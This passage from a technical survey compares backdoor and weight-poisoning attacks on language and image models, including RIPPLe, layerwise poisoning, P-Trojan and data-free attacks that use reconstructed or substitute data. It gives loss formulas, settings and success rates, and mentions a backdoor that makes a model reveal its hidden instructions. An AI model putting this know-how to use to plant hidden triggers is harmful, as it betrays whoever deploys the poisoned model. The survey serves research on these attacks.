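| Sentiment | SST-2 (task data) | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| Toxicity | OffensEval (task data) | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
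| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
| Spam | Enron (task data) | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam | Lingspam | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

In the sentiment experiments, plain poisoning failed only when IMDb was the proxy. It flipped just 14.5% of the labels and lowered the victim's accuracy by almost ten points, while RIPPLe flipped 99.8% and lowered accuracy by almost nothing. With Yelp's restaurant reviews or Amazon's product reviews as the proxy, plain poisoning also flipped 100% of the labels, so RIPPLe's penalty improved only clean accuracy, by 1.6 and 0.8 points respectively.

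In toxicity detection, using proxy data instead of the victim's task data lowered the success rate of plain poisoning by 20 to 25 percentage points and that of RIPPLe by 13 to 20. Adding embedding surgery recovered nearly all of the loss. The words that surgery needs seem to be similar across these datasets, since "thank" is on all three word lists.

The spam attacks mostly failed. Plain poisoning broke the filter, leaving it with a macro F1 of 41.0, so its 97% success rate is misleading. A filter that let every message through would score 41.0 if about 70% of the test messages were legitimate, so most of that 97% is probably spam that would have passed without a trigger. When the attacker had Enron's own data, RIPPLe kept the filter intact, but its success rate was no higher than an unattacked model's. Only surgery with the task data produced a partly effective backdoor in a working filter,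 with a success rate of 57.8%. With Lingspam the success rate was slightly higher, but macro F1 fell by 30 points, which a victim would be likely to notice. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to attack because it contains such obvious signs, including repeated talk of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

The Lingspam attack also used some of the victim's data. For the other tasks, the researchers tuned the attack on IMDb and set $\lambda$ to 0.1. On spam this value stopped the model from learning the backdoor, so they lowered it to 0.00001 using held-out emails from Enron, the victim's dataset, which an attacker with only Lingspam would not have had.

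### How close a proxy must be

Subject matter is a poor guide to which proxy dataset will work. IMDb and SST-2 are both made up of film reviews, yet IMDb was the only proxy for SST-2 that failed with plain poisoning. Text length fits these results better. *SSMBA* (2020), a paper on training data for text models, gives average lengths of 11 words for SST-2, 138 for Yelp and 296 for IMDb, so the proxy that failed was the furthest from SST-2 in length.

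That explanation doesn't hold up well either. When Kurita and colleagues replaced BERT with XLNet, another language model of the time, plain poisoning had a success rate of 94.9% with IMDb and only 50.5% with Yelp. Yang and colleagues, using BERT, got 94.16% from the same IMDb data that had produced 14.5%. A difference in training may partly explain the gap. Yang and colleagues chose the version of the poisoned model with the highest success rate among those that had lost no more than one point of clean accuracy, while Kurita and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. The appendix by Kurita and colleagues gives that number for plain poisoning as 1,250 in a table and 5,000 in the text. Because the same IMDb data produced success rates of both 14.5% and 94%, the success rate is weak evidence of how similar the two datasets are.

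Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, in which the attacker has SST-2 and the victim fine-tunes on IMDb. RIPPLe with surgery reached an attack success rate of 98.21%, compared with 34.60% for plain poisoning. It lowered clean accuracy from 93.40% to 88.59%. Clean accuracy was almost the same, 88.69%, when the attacker had IMDb itself, so nearly all of the loss came from the method rather than from the use of proxy data.

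Many of the sentiment and toxicity results are so close to 100% that a difference between task data and proxy data may not show. The difference appears when the victim trains more aggressively. Kurita and colleagues raised the victim's learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 32 to eight. These changes lowered a clean model's accuracy on SST-2 by two points. The table gives the attacks' success rates under these settings.

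| Victim's task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 (task data) | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Toxicity | OffensEval (task data) | 56.7 | 64.2 | 100 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 57.1 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 49.6 | 66.7 | 91.3 |

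On sentiment, RIPPLe scored 21 to 40 points lower with a proxy dataset than with the task data, and with Yelp or Amazon as the proxy, the penalty did worse than plain poisoning. With surgery, the drop was 7 to 13 points. A gradient computed on a proxy dataset therefore seems to be a weaker substitute than a word list taken from one. Surgery alone, without poisoning the other parameters, achieved 38.6% with task data and 30.1% to 32.7% with proxies. An attacker with proxy data can't count on the near-perfect results in the earlier table, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning rate in advance.

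### Layerwise weight poisoning

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) explained that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor because ordinary poisoning and fine-tuning both change mainly the upper layers. Ordinary poisoning does so because it calculates its loss from the model's last layer. Layerwise poisoning also puts the backdoor in the lower layers, where it has a better chance of surviving even if the victim trains every layer.

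The attacker applies the loss at every layer. Let $h_i(x)$ be the model's representation of a text at layer $i$, and $c$ a single classifier that all the layers share. The attacker minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(c(h_i(T(x))),\,y_t\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(c(h_i(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

so that even the first layers have to tell triggered from clean text. (The formula in the paper pairs the target label with the clean text, apparently by mistake.) After the victim's fine-tuning, the lower layers still responded to the trigger and the effect faded only in the top few.

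Like RIPPLe, this method requires the attacker to have either the victim's dataset or a labelled proxy for the same task. Li, Song and colleagues suggest that unlabelled general text could also work, but they did not test it. They tested each pair of datasets in both directions, which shows whether each is a good proxy for the other. The victim used a high learning rate, 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam. The RIPPLe baseline did not include surgery, and each text contained only one trigger. The table gives success rates.

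| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

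One dataset can be a good proxy for another even when the reverse is not true. The layerwise attack lost only 5.5 points when it used IMDb data instead of SST-2 data against an SST-2 victim, but it lost 29 points when it used SST-2 data against an IMDb victim. Enron data worked almost as well as Lingspam data against a Lingspam victim, while Lingspam data was useless against an Enron victim.

Li, Song and colleagues propose the same explanation for the film reviews as Yang and colleagues, namely text length. This is reasonable, because a single trigger has much more text to outweigh in a long review. When Li, Song and colleagues put ten triggers into each IMDb review instead of one, the success rate of the layerwise attack rose from 15.0% to 55.7%. The attacker can therefore make up for a proxy's short texts by inserting more triggers when using the backdoor, without having seen the victim's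 data.

The size of the victim's dataset probably affects the email results. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on large datasets lowers success rates considerably, as does testing on long texts, and warned that researchers may have overestimated these attacks. Their version of Lingspam has only 2,604 training messages, so three passes in batches of 32 come to about 245 updates, which leaves little opportunity to overwrite the backdoor. Message length doesn't explain the results. Lingspam messages average 695 words in their version, about twice as many as Enron's, so if length were the cause, Lingspam should have been the better proxy.

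But size can't be the whole explanation, because the same Enron victim was vulnerable to Enron data and not to Lingspam. Lingspam may be too narrow. If its legitimate messages are mostly about linguistics, a model can learn to recognise that subject without learning much about legitimate email in general. Clean performance stayed at or above a macro F1 of 98.6 in these runs, without the 30-point loss that Kurita and colleagues saw with the same two datasets. The victim's higher learning rate may have reversed any such loss and also removed the backdoor.

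*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that models are more susceptible to weight poisoning when the victim trains only a small set of parameters than when the victim trains all of them.

### Results on newer language models

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 used BERT and XLNet, which are small by current standards. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, repeated plain poisoning on three newer models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted the backdoor with SST-2 data and then fine-tuned on clean SST-2, so the attacker in effect had full data knowledge. The clean fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 70% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 46% to 0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 87% to 4% on LLaMA3.2-1B. On BERT, the success rate of plain poisoning with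 the same dataset had still been 100% after fine-tuning.

Their own attack, P-Trojan, also addresses the conflict between gradients. Whereas RIPPLe keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the parameters to avoid a negative inner product, P-Trojan first searches for a trigger whose poisoning gradient points in nearly the same direction as the clean one, then poisons the model in the ordinary way. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths and ranges from −1 to 1. For the gradients $(1,-2)$ and $(1,1)$, it is $-1/\sqrt{10}$, or about −0.32. In the reported comparison, the similarity was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the chosen one. The backdoor still had a 100% success rate on all three models after the clean fine-tuning.

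Cui, Han and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the victim's data, and they describe fine-tuning on clean SST-2 as the worst case for the attacker. For P-Trojan it may be closer to the best case, because the attacker aligned the trigger with that task, and further training on it should reinforce the backdoor. Results from a later stage, in which the victim also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics, support this reading. The success rate stayed at 100% when the victim mixed SST-2 examples into the new data but dropped to 67% without them.

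Other recent evidence suggests that backdoors can partly survive training on a different task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted with programming data, that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model classified news almost as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor. FAB, the attack that simulates the victim's fine-tuning, runs only 50 simulated steps at a time, while the victims in its main tests trained for 2,000. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that general data worked at least as well for this simulation as data resembling the victim's. In FAB, however, the fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour, and the input needs no trigger. Survival is also far from assured. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues lists several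 kinds of attack on language models' safety training that plant backdoors a victim can remove simply by repeating that training.

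## Replacing task data with reconstructed or unrelated data

The attacks on text classifiers in the previous section all used labelled examples from the victim's task or a similar one. An attacker at a model repository may have no such examples, but still has the model. The attacker can reconstruct training examples from the traces they left in its parameters. The model also produces an output for any picture, so the attacker can instead collect unrelated pictures and use the original model's outputs as labels. Both approaches assume that the victim deploys the altered model directly, so the attacker only needs data that can train the model to respond to the trigger and preserve its performance on clean inputs.

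### Reconstructing training data from the model

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, reconstructed the examples. Their attacker can read and change every parameter but has none of the training or test data. Unlike in ordinary training, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker changes the pixels, in small steps that raise the model's confidence in a chosen label. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$ for picture $x$, each step is

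$$x \;\leftarrow\; \text{smooth}\Big(x-\eta\,\nabla_x\big(1-p_k(x)\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and "smooth" evens out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For a face-recognition model, the attacker starts from the average of many faces in a public dataset. The model might match this average face to Ana with a probability of only 0.1, and the attacker adjusts it until the probability is close to 1. Doing the same for everyone the model knows gives one picture per label.

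Most of the reconstructed pictures look nothing like the people they stand for. Retraining on them can still preserve clean performance, because the original model strongly associates each picture with a label and retraining maintains those associations. Smoothing the pictures helps a little, and in one comparison it raised the altered model's score on clean photographs from 69.7% to 71.4%.

The attacker computes the trigger in a similar way. After choosing the trigger's shape and position, the attacker selects a neuron in one of the middle layers and adjusts the pixels inside the shape until that neuron's output is high. In one test, the output rose from 0 to 107. The attacker then retrains only the layers after this neuron, using two copies of each reconstructed picture, one unchanged with its own label and one with the trigger and the target label.

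Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five models. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent for all but the driving model. That model outputs a steering angle, so the table gives its squared error instead, and a high error on triggered inputs means the attack worked.

| Model | Clean performance, before → after | Result on triggered task inputs | Time to reconstruct the data |
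|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0 → 75.4 | 95.5 | 5,000 minutes |
| Speech recognition | 99.0 → 96.0 | 100 | 400 minutes |
| Age from a photograph | 55.8 → 55.6 | 100 | 350 minutes |
| Attitude of a sentence | 79.0 → 75.5 | 90.8 | 100 minutes |
| Driving in a simulator | 0.018 → 0.018 | 0.393 | 100 minutes |

Reconstruction time grows with the number of labels. The face-recognition network has 2,622 labels, one per person. Reconstructing a picture for each took about two minutes, or three and a half days in total, although the paper's text describes the whole attack as possible within a day. The reconstruction ran on a laptop processor, so better hardware would shorten it considerably, but the attacker would still have to produce a picture for every label.

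Lv and colleagues argue that this limits the method to classifiers. The driving model is an exception, since it outputs a number, but the objection holds for a model that writes captions, because there is no list of possible sentences to work through. They also object that the attacker can't use an existing object, such as a stop sign, as the trigger, because the method computes the trigger's pixels.

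The trigger also had to be fairly conspicuous. When it covered 10% of the picture, the face-recognition attack succeeded every time and did not reduce clean accuracy. At 4%, the success rate was 71.5% and clean accuracy fell by 22.8 percentage points. Blending the trigger into the photograph also weakened the attack, which succeeded 98.8% of the time with an opaque trigger but only 36.2% of the time with one that was 70% transparent.

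To simulate a victim who trains the model after the attack, Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the altered age model to recognise gender instead. The new model scored 76.2% on clean photographs and 56.0% on triggered ones, while a model adapted from the unaltered original scored 76.7% and 74.8%. As in Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish signs, the trigger still caused errors, but the attacker could no longer choose the model's answer.

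### Using the original model's outputs as labels

Before settling on reconstruction, Liu and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding the trigger to photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public dataset with none of the people the network had been trained to recognize. They trained the network on these photographs with a technique designed to teach a model new examples without disturbing what it had learned from old ones. The backdoor worked on 99% of triggered LFW photographs but on only 36% of triggered photographs of people from the network's original training. They concluded that the technique changed the network too little to override what it had learned about those people.

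Five years later, Lv and colleagues used LFW to plant a backdoor in the same face-recognition network, computing the trigger with Liu and colleagues' method. Their success rate on the people the network was originally trained to recognize was 96.86%. This suggests that the earlier attempt failed because of how the researchers trained the network, not because the photographs showed the wrong people.

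Lv and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read and change the model's parameters. The attacker collects a set of substitute data $S$, such as pictures from the internet, removes redundant samples and adds the trigger to a subset $P$ of the rest. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on both sets. Fine-tuning requires a target for the clean pictures, but substitute data has no correct labels. For example, if the model classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign, none of its labels fits a photograph of an orchid.

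The original model supplies the missing targets. For any picture, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The traffic-sign model gives the orchid 43 logits, and the attacker trains the altered model to give it the same 43. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $z_\theta(x)$ for the logits of a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is

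$$\sum_{x\in S}\ell\big(z_\theta(x),\,z_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x\in P}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big).$$

The sum on the left is a distillation loss, where $\ell$ measures how far the altered model's logits depart from the original's. The term on the right is the trigger term from *BadNets*, computed on substitute pictures and weighted by $\lambda$. Lv and colleagues expect substitute pictures to work because the model learns to link the trigger to the target label and to treat everything behind it as noise. A model that learns to ignore the background may also lose the ability to classify it, which the distillation loss is meant to prevent.

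### Adjusting the weight during training

A large $\lambda$ teaches the trigger at the expense of clean performance, and a small one does the reverse. Lv and colleagues therefore change it as training goes on. They set aside some substitute data and use it to measure two things before each round of training. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the two models' logits on clean pictures, and $A$ is the attack success rate on triggered ones. The weight starts at 1 and changes by

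$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \lambda + 0.05\,(C-A).$$

If the clean similarity is 0.99 but the trigger works on only 40% of the pictures, the new weight is $1+0.05\times(0.99-0.40)=1.0295$, so the trigger term counts about 3% more in the next round. If the gap stayed at 0.59, the weight would take 34 rounds to double. If the success rate later exceeds the similarity, the weight falls. Training stops when the similarity and the success rate both pass thresholds the attacker has set.

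With the weight fixed, the backdoor worked, but accuracy fell by 13.70 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small pictures in ten classes), 14.03 on face recognition and 10.67 on traffic signs. With the changing weight, no classifier in the main results lost more than two points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the changing weight from that of the stopping rule, which can also prevent accuracy loss by ending training early.

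Both measurements come from substitute data, so the attacker can apply this rule without any task data. However, the success rate on substitute data can overstate the success rate on the task's own data. Liu and colleagues' failed experiment was an extreme case, with a success rate of 99% on unfamiliar faces and 36% on familiar ones. The gap was smaller in Lv and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, where a small trigger worked on 74.16% of the substitute pictures but only 51.97% of the task's own.

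### Results on eight tasks

Lv and colleagues tested nine models on eight tasks. In the table, clean performance for the classifiers is accuracy in per cent. The Fashion-MNIST model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and redraws it. Its score is structural similarity, which is 1 when the redrawn picture matches the intended one exactly. The MSCOCO model writes captions and is scored by BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in words and short phrases with a reference caption and also has a maximum of 1. The success column uses the same measures to compare the output on triggered task inputs with the attacker's target. For the classifiers, this column probably includes inputs that already belonged to the target class.

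| Task | Substitute data | Clean performance, before → after | Attack success | Logit similarity, substitute / task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, ViT | CelebA faces | 80.56 → 80.22 | 100 | 0.9891 / 0.9857 |
| ImageNet objects, VGG16 | CelebA faces | 70.52 → 70.16 | 99.31 | 0.9994 / 0.9976 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 objects | 98.08 → 96.10 | 94.46 | 0.9934 / 0.9981 |
| VGGFace faces | LFW faces | 79.08 → 77.22 | 100 | 0.9861 / 0.9893 |
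| CIFAR-10 objects | CIFAR-100 objects | 90.38 → 89.37 | 99.71 | 0.9999 / 0.9746 |
| IMDb film reviews | News sentences | 83.55 → 81.70 | 100 | 0.9842 / 0.9769 |
| Income from census records | Forest measurements | 80.62 → 80.65 | 98.19 | 0.9645 / 0.9381 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.9620 → 0.9284 | 0.9418 | 0.9438 / 0.9501 |
| MSCOCO captions | Flickr8k photographs | 0.2409 → 0.2365 | 0.7771 | 0.9680 / 0.9316 |

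The paper's text gives a loss of 0.0183 for captioning, but the scores before and after the attack in its tables differ by only 0.0044. For Fashion-MNIST, the printed loss is 0.0349, while the scores differ by 0.0336. The figures given earlier come from the tables.

Some of the high success rates depend on well-chosen settings. The 99.71% on CIFAR-10 came from adding the trigger to 1% of the substitute pictures and retraining only the last part of the network. Adding it to 0.5%, 5% or 10% gave success rates between 90.91% and 91.95%, and retraining more of the network gave about 95%. An attacker could have found the better settings without task data, because they also gave the highest success rate on substitute data. The method worked less well for planting several backdoors at once. With two triggers, each with its own target label, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.44%, and with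 three it was 56.40%.

### Does agreement on unrelated inputs carry over?

Lv and colleagues argue that clean performance falls only slightly because the altered model's logits are matched to the original's. They reason that if the two models agree on all the substitute data, they should agree elsewhere. This can't be true in general, because the backdoored model agrees with the original on a clean substitute picture but disagrees once the same picture carries the trigger. A large network can match the original's outputs on one set of inputs and still differ on others, which could include the inputs of the real task.

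A simplified case shows when agreement does carry over. Suppose the attacker changes only the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features $h(x)$ by a table of weights $W$ to produce the logits. If the attack changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the logits change by $\Delta W\,h(x)$. Now suppose that the features of a task picture $x$ are a weighted mixture of the features of substitute pictures $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with weights $a_i$. Then

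$$\Delta W\,h(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\Delta W\,h(x_i).$$

Training has made every $\Delta W\,h(x_i)$ small, so the change on the task picture is small too, provided the mixture doesn't need very large weights. The substitute data must therefore cover the features that the model uses on its real task, such as edges, textures and shapes, but it doesn't have to show the same things. Training doesn't limit the change on a feature that no substitute picture activates. Most of these attacks changed more than the last layer, so the argument explains why matching can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

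The table shows that, for these attacks, similarity on the substitute data was a fair guide to similarity on the task's own data. The logits matched slightly better there for traffic signs, faces and clothing, but less well for the other six models, with the largest drops for captions (0.0364), census records (0.0264) and CIFAR-10 (0.0253).

Unrelated data was not a fair guide for TrojanNet, another attack that Lv and colleagues measured. TrojanNet, published in 2020, adds a small separate network that detects the trigger. Its logit similarity was 0.9717 on ImageNet but only 0.6552 on CelebA faces, because the added network wrongly detected the trigger in many faces. An attacker who had only the faces would have thought the model was badly damaged when it was almost intact.

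Logit similarity is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Of all nine models, the traffic-sign classifier had the highest similarity on task data, 0.9981, and lost the most accuracy of any classifier, 1.98 points. The census model had a similarity of only 0.9381 and lost none. Cosine similarity compares whole lists of logits, while the label depends only on which logit is largest. If two classes have logits of 5.0 and 4.9 and the attack swaps them, the cosine similarity is still 0.9998 but the label is wrong. Lv and colleagues' attacker can observe the similarity but not the accuracy, so can't be sure the altered model would pass a victim's test.

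### How unrelated the substitute data was

Although the threat model excludes any data related to the task, three of the eight substitute sets are better described as proxy data. LFW contains photographs of faces, like the face-recognition network's data. CIFAR-100 consists of small pictures of objects and animals, like CIFAR-10, and Lv and colleagues removed only the pictures that appeared in both. Flickr8k contains photographs with captions, like MSCOCO. An attacker could easily get all three, but the results for those tasks don't show that unrelated data is enough.

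The other five tasks are better evidence. Celebrity faces replaced the thousand classes of ImageNet, and general objects replaced traffic signs. The film-review classifier was fine-tuned on sentences from news articles, which are in the same language but on different subjects. Handwritten digits replaced pictures of clothing in the same small greyscale format. The strangest substitute was measurements of forest land, which replaced the census model's data about people. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0 to 1.98 points across the four classification tasks.

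For ImageNet, Lv and colleagues compared three datasets: 5,000 ImageNet pictures (five per class), CelebA faces, and composites of four CelebA pictures each. They considered the composites the least similar to ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy, with the change in brackets, and attack success rate.

| Data for the attack | ViT | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 80.54 (−0.02) / 99.95 | 70.47 (−0.05) / 100 |
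| Faces | 79.74 (−0.82) / 100 | 69.87 (−0.65) / 99.31 |
| Composites of four faces | 80.22 (−0.34) / 100 | 70.16 (−0.36) / 99.02 |

Task data preserved accuracy best, but by less than one point. The composites did better than the single faces, so being less like ImageNet did no harm here. Four faces with four backgrounds may activate a wider range of features than one, which would fit the argument about coverage, but a difference of less than half a point from single experiments is weak evidence. (The main results list 80.22% and 70.16% as the accuracies with CelebA faces, while this comparison assigns the same figures to the composites. The loss is below one point either way.)

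In another test, Lv and colleagues fine-tuned both models on faces with the ordinary *BadNets* loss instead of their own. The trigger worked almost every time, but clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. They attribute the difference to their loss function. The test is somewhat one-sided, since the *BadNets* loss needs a correct label for each clean picture and no ImageNet class is correct for the faces. But it shows that unrelated pictures alone can't preserve performance and that the attacker also needs suitable targets, which here came from the original model.

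The claim that the background hardly matters when teaching the trigger holds only for large triggers. On CIFAR-10, Lv and colleagues compared their attack with *BadNets*, which used the task's own data. The table gives success rates for square triggers on images 32 pixels wide. The last column is for triggers computed from the model using Liu and colleagues' method.

| Trigger width | *BadNets*, task data | Lv and colleagues, plain trigger | Lv and colleagues, computed trigger |
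|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 95.27 | 51.97 | 90.77 |
| 5 pixels | 98.22 | 86.79 | 92.08 |
| 6 pixels | 99.47 | 91.02 | 93.98 |
| 8 pixels | 99.89 | 99.71 | 99.42 |

Clean accuracy was within one point across each row. Replacing the task data had almost no effect on attack success with the largest trigger, but lowered it by 43 points with the smallest plain trigger, even though the substitute, CIFAR-100, resembles the task data. A small trigger has to override the influence of the rest of the image, and the model seems to need training on the kind of image in which the trigger will appear. Computing the trigger from the model recovered most of the loss. Access to the parameters can therefore make up for missing data both in teaching the model the trigger and in preserving clean performance.

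### Time saved by using less data

Fine-tuning on everything the attacker collects can take days, so Lv and colleagues first discard pictures that resemble others. They score the similarity of two samples as

$$\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)=\cos(x_i,x_j)\cdot\cos\big(z_{\theta_0}(x_i),\,z_{\theta_0}(x_j)\big),$$

which is high when the inputs look alike and the original model also responds to them alike. Comparing every pair in a set of $m$ samples would take about $m^2$ comparisons. They therefore divide the set into batches of $n$, which needs only about $m\times n$. Within a batch, the procedure starts from a random sample, keeps the one least similar to it, then the one least similar to that, and so on until it has enough.

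They tested this on three large models, keeping either all the substitute data or 2% of it. For the GPT-2 film-review model, the full set contained about 4 million texts made by joining sentences from a much smaller collection. The two image models used 162,770 faces.

| Model | Injection time, all data → 2% | Clean accuracy, all data → 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 87.74 → 2.05 hours | 81.86 → 81.70 |
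| ViT | 71.85 → 1.19 hours | 78.68 → 78.59 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 74.23 → 1.06 hours | 80.03 → 79.92 |

The success rate was 100% throughout, and choosing the samples took less than a minute. (The paper's text assigns the three longer times to ViT, VGG16 and GPT-2, in that order. ViT's clean accuracy here is also about 1.5 points lower than in the main results.)

Attackers therefore need much less substitute data than they can collect, and about 3,300 faces were enough for ViT. The experiment doesn't show that the selection procedure helped. Training on 2% of the data would be much faster however the attacker chose it, and Lv and colleagues report no comparison with a random 2%. The procedure also compares each new sample only with the last one it kept, so it can alternate between two groups of similar pictures and keep near-duplicates from both.

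### Comparison with earlier attacks

Lv and colleagues compared their method with three earlier attacks that also need no task data. DBIA, the most recent of them, works only on vision transformers, which are image models such as ViT. Each cell gives the earlier attack's result first, then the result of Lv and colleagues' method.

| Earlier attack | Model | Change in clean accuracy, in points | Attack success | Time in minutes |
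|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning Attack | VGGFace | −3.68 / −2.23 | 95.5 / 96.86 | 5,230.7 / 14.03 |
| TrojanNet | Inception V3 | −0.47 / −0.58 | 99.85 / 99.92 | 372.0 / 51.53 |
| DBIA | ViT | −1.90 / −0.43 | 79.25 / 100 | 30.13 / 3.58 |

The paper's text reports a loss of 0.50 points and a success rate of 99.98% for Lv and colleagues' attack in the comparison with TrojanNet, slightly better than the figures in the table. By either set of figures, the two attacks are about equally effective. The more important difference is that TrojanNet, like Guo and colleagues' lookup table, changes the model's architecture.

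The newer attack's advantage over the Trojaning Attack is smaller than it looks. Lv and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Trojaning Attack's results on their own system, so they copied its time from the original paper. That time was measured on a laptop processor, while theirs was measured on a powerful graphics card. The hardware difference may explain much of the ratio of more than 370 to 1, although not having to reconstruct 2,622 faces must also save time. The Trojaning Attack's loss of 3.68 points also mixes two experiments, because it subtracts the 75.4% that Liu and colleagues reported after their attack from the 79.08% that Lv and colleagues measured for the original network. Liu and colleagues measured 78.0% before their attack, so their loss was 2.6 points, close to the newer attack's 2.23.

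The two attackers also hold different data. Lv and colleagues used 5,200 photographs of faces for this comparison, while Liu and colleagues used public faces only to make the average picture that reconstruction started from. Lv and colleagues' newer attack is faster and works on more kinds of model, but an attacker without a suitable collection of pictures would still have a reason to reconstruct them.

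### Using only the samples to be misclassified

In their basic attack, Wang and colleagues allow neither reconstructed data nor a substitute collection, so Alice has only the photographs of herself that the face-recognition lock should label "Candy". If she simply fine-tunes the model on these, it begins to label other people "Candy" too. The attack therefore adds three penalties. With $M$ as the set of Alice's photographs, it minimises

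$$\sum_{x\in M}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y_t\big)+a\,L_D(x)+b\,L_{AD}(x)\Big]+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weights of the penalties. $L_D$ is a distillation loss on the model's outputs. $L_{AD}$ compares maps of the regions in each photograph that most influenced the two models' answers, and grows when the altered model relies on different regions from the original. The last term, called elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change parameters that seem important. The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient, over Alice's photographs, of the loss for the label that the original model gives. A parameter with twice the importance of another costs twice as much to move by the same amount.

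For each photograph, the attack loss trains the model to answer "Candy", while the distillation loss trains it to reproduce the original model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that a heavy distillation penalty made the attack fail more often, and they attribute this partly to the conflict between the two losses. The importance scores also miss parameters that matter for recognising other people but not for Alice's photographs, which leaves the attack free to change them.

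Wang and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers for 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, 20 people from the FaceScrub dataset and nine of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. They used 80% of the samples to be misclassified for training and the other 20% to measure success. The attack took 85 to 137 seconds. They describe the success rates as relatively high, with clean performance preserved, but they publish the rates only in charts, so we can't compare them precisely with those of the attacks above. They expected lower rates than for attacks with a trigger because a face varies from one photograph to the next, while a trigger stays the same.

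An attacker may need more data to choose the training settings. Wang and colleagues used a distillation weight of 4.0 for CIFAR-100 and lower weights for the other two models, and clean accuracy depended strongly on this weight and on the learning rate. They measured that accuracy on images from the model's own task, which Alice doesn't have. Lv and colleagues' attacker can at least monitor the logits on substitute data.

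Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker auxiliary images, calculated both distillation losses on those, and used Alice's photographs only to train the wrong answer. On FaceScrub, the success rate and clean accuracy both improved. The auxiliary images also came from FaceScrub, so they were much like the model's training data, but they included none of the photographs used to train the model or plant the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, auxiliary images barely helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that faces resemble each other enough for new ones to be informative, while the classes of CIFAR-100 differ too much.

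The small improvement that Wang and colleagues measured is compatible with Lv and colleagues' finding that pictures of faces can preserve an ImageNet classifier. Wang and colleagues added auxiliary images to an attack that already had three penalties against forgetting, while Lv and colleagues' attack relied on substitute data for all of its protection, so the data could have a large effect there.

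For attackers who can't find similar images, Wang and colleagues reconstructed images for each label from the model, much as Liu and colleagues had, and used them for the distillation losses. This also improved the attack on FaceScrub, the only dataset on which they tried it. The FaceScrub model had 20 labels, one for each person, so the attacker had far fewer to reconstruct than the 2,622 in Liu and colleagues' network.

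## Auxiliary data for models that generate text or images

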